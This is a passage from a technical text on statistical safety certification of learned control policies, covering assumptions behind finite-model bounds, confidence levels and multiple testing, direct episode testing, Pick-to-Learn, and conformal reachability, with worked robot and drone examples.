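The recorded state must contain everything that affects the probability of the next state. At the junction, the abstraction dropped the robot's speed even though it was available, but a loose wheel may not show up in any sensor data. Suppose that 10% of robots have a loose wheel and fail from Warning with probability 0.55, while the others fail with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.1, but the failure value from Normal for a robot with a loose wheel is 0.189, which is above even the worst-case bound of 0.182. Comparing failure rates across successive steps in Warning can reveal the hidden cause. Robots that survive one step there are less likely to have a loose wheel, so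 their chance of failing at the next such step falls to 0.075, whereas in a Markov chain it would stay at 0.1. This test would not reveal the cause if every robot in the trial were new.

The remedy is to add sensors or to include recent history in the state. Policies with memory need the same treatment, because they can respond differently to the same observation. Marzari and colleagues point out that most existing verification methods ignore this memory.

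The data must record every failure as a failure. If the robot logs a collision only when its bumper switch closes, and the switch misses one collision in five, a recorded failure probability of 0.1 means the true probability is 0.125. Nobody can detect this error from the log alone, because the missed collisions look like ordinary returns to Normal. Someone has to review a random sample of runs by other means, such as video, and widen the ranges to allow for the share missed. Some failures also cannot be identified from a single state. Prashant and Easwaran give the example of a vehicle whose average speed exceeds a limit over some period, and they label whole runs as safe or unsafe for this reason. A finite model can handle such a failure by including the running average in its state.

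The deployed policy must be the one that the analyst examined. Engineers might compress a network to fit the robot's processor, and the compressed version might brake later in some states. This is the easiest condition to check, because the analyst can compare the files or run both versions on the recorded states. If the two versions choose different actions on average at one step in 1,000 during the original policy's 50-step runs, their probabilities of failing within 50 steps differ by at most 0.05. Larger changes require a new analysis, usually with new data.

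| Condition | Example of a violation | Can data reveal it? | Repair | Does direct testing need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed system is the one sampled | Polished floor | Only data from the deployment site | Sample there or enlarge the uncertainty set | Yes |
| The probabilities are constant | Worn brakes | Past drift only | Recertify or add wear to the state | Yes |
| The state is complete | Loose wheel | Often, through dependence on history | Add sensors or history | No |
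| Failure labels are correct | Missed collisions | Only with an independent record | Review a random sample of runs | Yes |
| The deployed policy is the one analysed | Compressed network | Yes | Compare the versions or test again | Yes |

Direct testing means running the policy for many episodes and counting the failures. The state does not have to include everything that affects failure, such as whether a wheel is loose, because the count includes failures caused by loose wheels. Loose wheels only have to be as common in the test as in use.

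### What the confidence level covers

Even when all five conditions hold, an unlucky sample can produce a bound that is too low. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) states its guarantee with two probabilities. With confidence at least $1-\delta$ over the sampled disturbances, if the paper's procedure accepts a system, that system stays safe for a fixed number of steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. So $\delta$ limits the chance that an unlucky sample leads the procedure to accept a system whose probability of failing within those steps exceeds $\epsilon$.

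For example, suppose that an operator accepts any policy that completes 299 independent episodes without failing. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes passes with probability

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495,$$

and a worse policy is even less likely to pass. After a pass, the operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1% per episode.

The chance that an accepted policy meets the limit can still be below 95%. Suppose that 1,000 policies take the test, of which 900 fail in slightly more than 1% of episodes and 100 fail in 0.1%. About 45 of the first group and 74 of the second pass. So about 38% of the accepted policies exceed the limit, even though the procedure accepts only about 5% of the policies that exceed it. To estimate the chance that an accepted policy is safe, the operator would also need to know what share of all the tested policies are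 safe.

### Choosing among candidates with the same data

The 95% confidence level applies to a test of a single policy. If 20 policies each fail in slightly more than 1% of episodes, and each is tested on its own 299 episodes, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. An operator who deploys whichever policy passes therefore has much less than 95% confidence in it.

The union bound corrects this by dividing the allowed 5% among the 20 candidates, which raises the requirement from 299 to 597 episodes each. With 1,000 candidates, each needs 986. Alternatively, the operator can choose a policy by any method and then test only that policy on 299 new episodes.

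The same correction applies to an analyst who tries several abstractions on one data set and reports the lowest bound. The count must include abandoned attempts. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison in which a rival method tries nine ways of splitting the data, each at 99% confidence, and keeps the best. The paper notes that the joint confidence is then only 91%. When a neural encoder produces the abstraction, training searches a continuous range of groupings, so there is no number of attempts to divide by. The simplest solution is to fix the encoder and then certify it with fresh data.

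Proofs can also contain this mistake. Wu and colleagues question earlier work on barrier functions, whose values certify that a system stays within a safe set. Some proofs take an inequality that holds for one fixed function and apply it to a function chosen from the data. That step needs further justification.

Comparing abstract policies within one uncertainty set needs no correction. It becomes necessary again if the analyst changes the regions or recalculates the set.

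### Testing the policy directly

If all 299 test episodes succeed, the failure probability is at most 1% with 95% confidence, so an engineer may reasonably question the need for a finite model. The test requires no grouping of states and no estimates of transition probabilities. It also works when some episodes fail, because the Clopper-Pearson upper limit allows for any number of failures. The test needs only an upper limit, so the full 5% chance of error can be assigned to it. Certifying the same 1% limit while allowing one failure requires 473 episodes.

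Testing the robot directly takes far fewer steps than learning a model. To measure the robot's discounted failure value, the operator can start each run in Normal and end it with probability 0.1 before every step. The share of runs that fail estimates the value, which is 0.041. If 12 of 300 runs fail, the upper limit on the value is 0.064 with 95% confidence. These runs would take fewer than 3,000 steps. The learned model took about 130,000 steps, and its tightest worst-case bound was 0.056.

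The gap is even larger in the mountain car experiment. DARSY's lowest guarantee there was 0.055, but the policy's 1,000 successful simulated runs alone support a lower limit of 0.993 at the same 99.9% confidence, if the runs are independent.

Direct testing requires many episodes when the tolerated risk is very low. Certifying a failure probability of 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes without a failure, and certifying a probability of one in a million takes about 3 million. Marzari and colleagues warn that many safety-critical failures are rare events over long horizons.

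A finite model can tighten the bound on the probability of a rare accident if the accident consists of several more likely steps. Suppose that an accident requires four steps in sequence, each with probability 0.1, and that the episode otherwise ends safely. The accident probability is then 0.0001. An analyst with a simulator could start 300 runs just before each step. If 30 of the 300 runs take the step each time, the upper limit for every step is 0.146 with 95% joint confidence, so the accident probability is at most $0.146^4 \approx 0.00045$. If all 1,200 runs started from the beginning instead, they would probably contain no accident and would limit the probability only to 0.0025. The limit of 0.00045 is valid only if the risk at each step does not depend on how the system got there.

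### What the abstraction adds and what it costs

A test that starts every episode in Normal gives no separate bound for a robot that starts in Warning, where the risk is higher. A finite model gives a value for every abstract state at once. It can also be used to compute other properties of the policy, such as the risk of failing within 10 or 100 steps. Recorded episodes can be reused to estimate some of these properties, but 50-step episodes cannot show how often the robot fails within 100 steps.

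An analyst who has counted transitions separately for each action can also use the model to evaluate a policy that has never run, as long as the data cover the actions that policy takes. Direct testing has to start again for each new policy.

A model also helps to find the source of the risk. For example, an engineer can see from the robot's worst case that direct failures from Normal should be investigated first. The operator learns from 299 successful episodes only that failures are uncommon.

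These benefits require more assumptions, such as a Lipschitz bound for a continuous system. Even when the assumptions hold, the resulting safety bound may be too loose to use. An operator with one policy, one starting distribution and one definition of failure should usually test the policy directly, if the tolerated risk is high enough to keep the number of test episodes practical.

### Pick-to-Learn

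Direct testing needs episodes that nobody used to design the policy. When data are scarce, setting some aside can make the policy worse. Pick-to-Learn, the method of Paccagnan and colleagues, avoids a fixed split by choosing which data to design with as it goes along:

1. Start with an initial policy and an empty training set.
2. Test the current policy on every recorded disturbance outside the training set.
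3. If it fails on any of them, add one to the training set, normally the one with the worst result, and design a new policy.
4. Stop when the policy succeeds on all the disturbances outside the training set.

The bound depends on how many disturbances end up in the training set. If a policy needed only a few of them and succeeds on all the rest, it is likely to succeed on new ones too. Let $k$ be the size of the training set, $N$ the total number of disturbances, and $X$ the number of failures in $N$ independent runs that each fail with probability $\epsilon$. The paper's equation for the upper limit $\epsilon$ simplifies to

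$$\epsilon N \Pr(X = k) = \delta \Pr(X > k),$$

where the solution must be at least $k/N$. For example, if the training set contains 6 of 49 disturbances, the failure probability is at most about 0.33 with 99.2% confidence. Treating the other 43 as an ordinary test with no failures would give 0.11. That figure would be invalid, because the procedure kept changing the policy until no failures remained among them.

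Any algorithm can design the policy, including one that uses an interval MDP. Paccagnan and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to reach a goal within 64 steps in gusty wind without entering unsafe areas. Inside Pick-to-Learn, the interval MDP was used only to generate candidate policies, so its ranges did not have to contain the true probabilities with high confidence, and the experiment set that confidence to 50%. With 50 recorded wind sequences, Pick-to-Learn guaranteed a success probability that averaged more than 64% over 100 repetitions, compared with 38% for a conventional interval MDP that provided its own guarantee. Both guarantees had 99.2% confidence. Pick-to-Learn also produced better policies, particularly when there were few recordings.

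The bounds can still be well above the true risk. On a simple linear control task with 128 recorded episodes, the average upper bound on the probability of exceeding a cost threshold was 0.294, while the actual probability was 0.164. A PAC-Bayes method, which penalizes departures from a predetermined distribution over policies, gave an average bound of 0.353.

The guarantee requires the recorded episodes to be independent draws from the distribution that the policy will face, though disturbances within an episode can depend on one another. The designer must also be able to compute how a new policy would have performed under a recorded disturbance, which requires equations of motion or a simulator. In the drone experiment, every episode began at the same point, so the certificate covers only that starting point, whereas a valid interval MDP bounds the risk from every region. If the policy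 is trained and will not change, an ordinary test on new episodes is enough.

### Conformal reachability

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a margin around new predictions. If a model's error was below 5 centimetres in 90% of past runs, a margin of 5 centimetres should contain the outcome of about 90% of new runs from the same distribution. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply this to whole paths:

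1. Train a neural network to predict the next state, and apply it repeatedly to predict the policy's path from a given start.
2. Run the policy 1,000 times in the real environment and measure how far it departs from the predicted path at each step.
3. Choose margins wide enough to contain the whole real path in 90% of runs.
4. For 2,000 new starting states, check whether the predicted path with its margins touches an unsafe state.

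Let $v$ be the share of the $N$ new starts that pass the check, and $\alpha$ the share of paths allowed to leave the margins. The paper's lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

$$\left(v - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

With $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.829 even if every start passes, so these settings cannot certify a failure probability below 17%. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs had failed, direct testing would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability with 95% confidence.

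The formula should also subtract $\alpha$ instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$. Multiplying assumes that the margins hold with probability 90% from every start, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starts, and the paths that leave the margins might all begin at starts that pass the check. The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. By a formula that Paccagnan and colleagues give for a single set, margins based on 900 runs miss at most 12% of paths, with 97.5% confidence. The value $1-\delta$ is a confidence level, so the safety probability should not be multiplied by it.

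With these changes, the bound is $v - 0.03 - 0.12$ with 95% confidence. This is 0.85 if every start passes, slightly better than the original formula gives. If only 60% pass, it is 0.45, while the original gives 0.49.

The method can handle systems too large for a finite model because it does not group states or assume smooth dynamics. Ma and colleagues tested it in seven simulated settings, including a driving task with 72 dimensions. They also trained their policies to make the predicted paths easier to verify. When balancing a pole on a cart, their policy had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five competing training methods produced a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

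The margins cover the whole path, so an analyst can use them to check several definitions of failure. However, the margins apply only to the policy and the distribution of starting states used in calibration. The method also assumes that the system's state is fully observable, which Ma and colleagues call the most important open problem in their work.

In the two main drone tasks, two of the competing policies also had high guaranteed safety over relatively long horizons, but only because they had learned to stay almost in place and made little progress towards the goal. An operator therefore needs to check a policy's performance as well as its safety bound.
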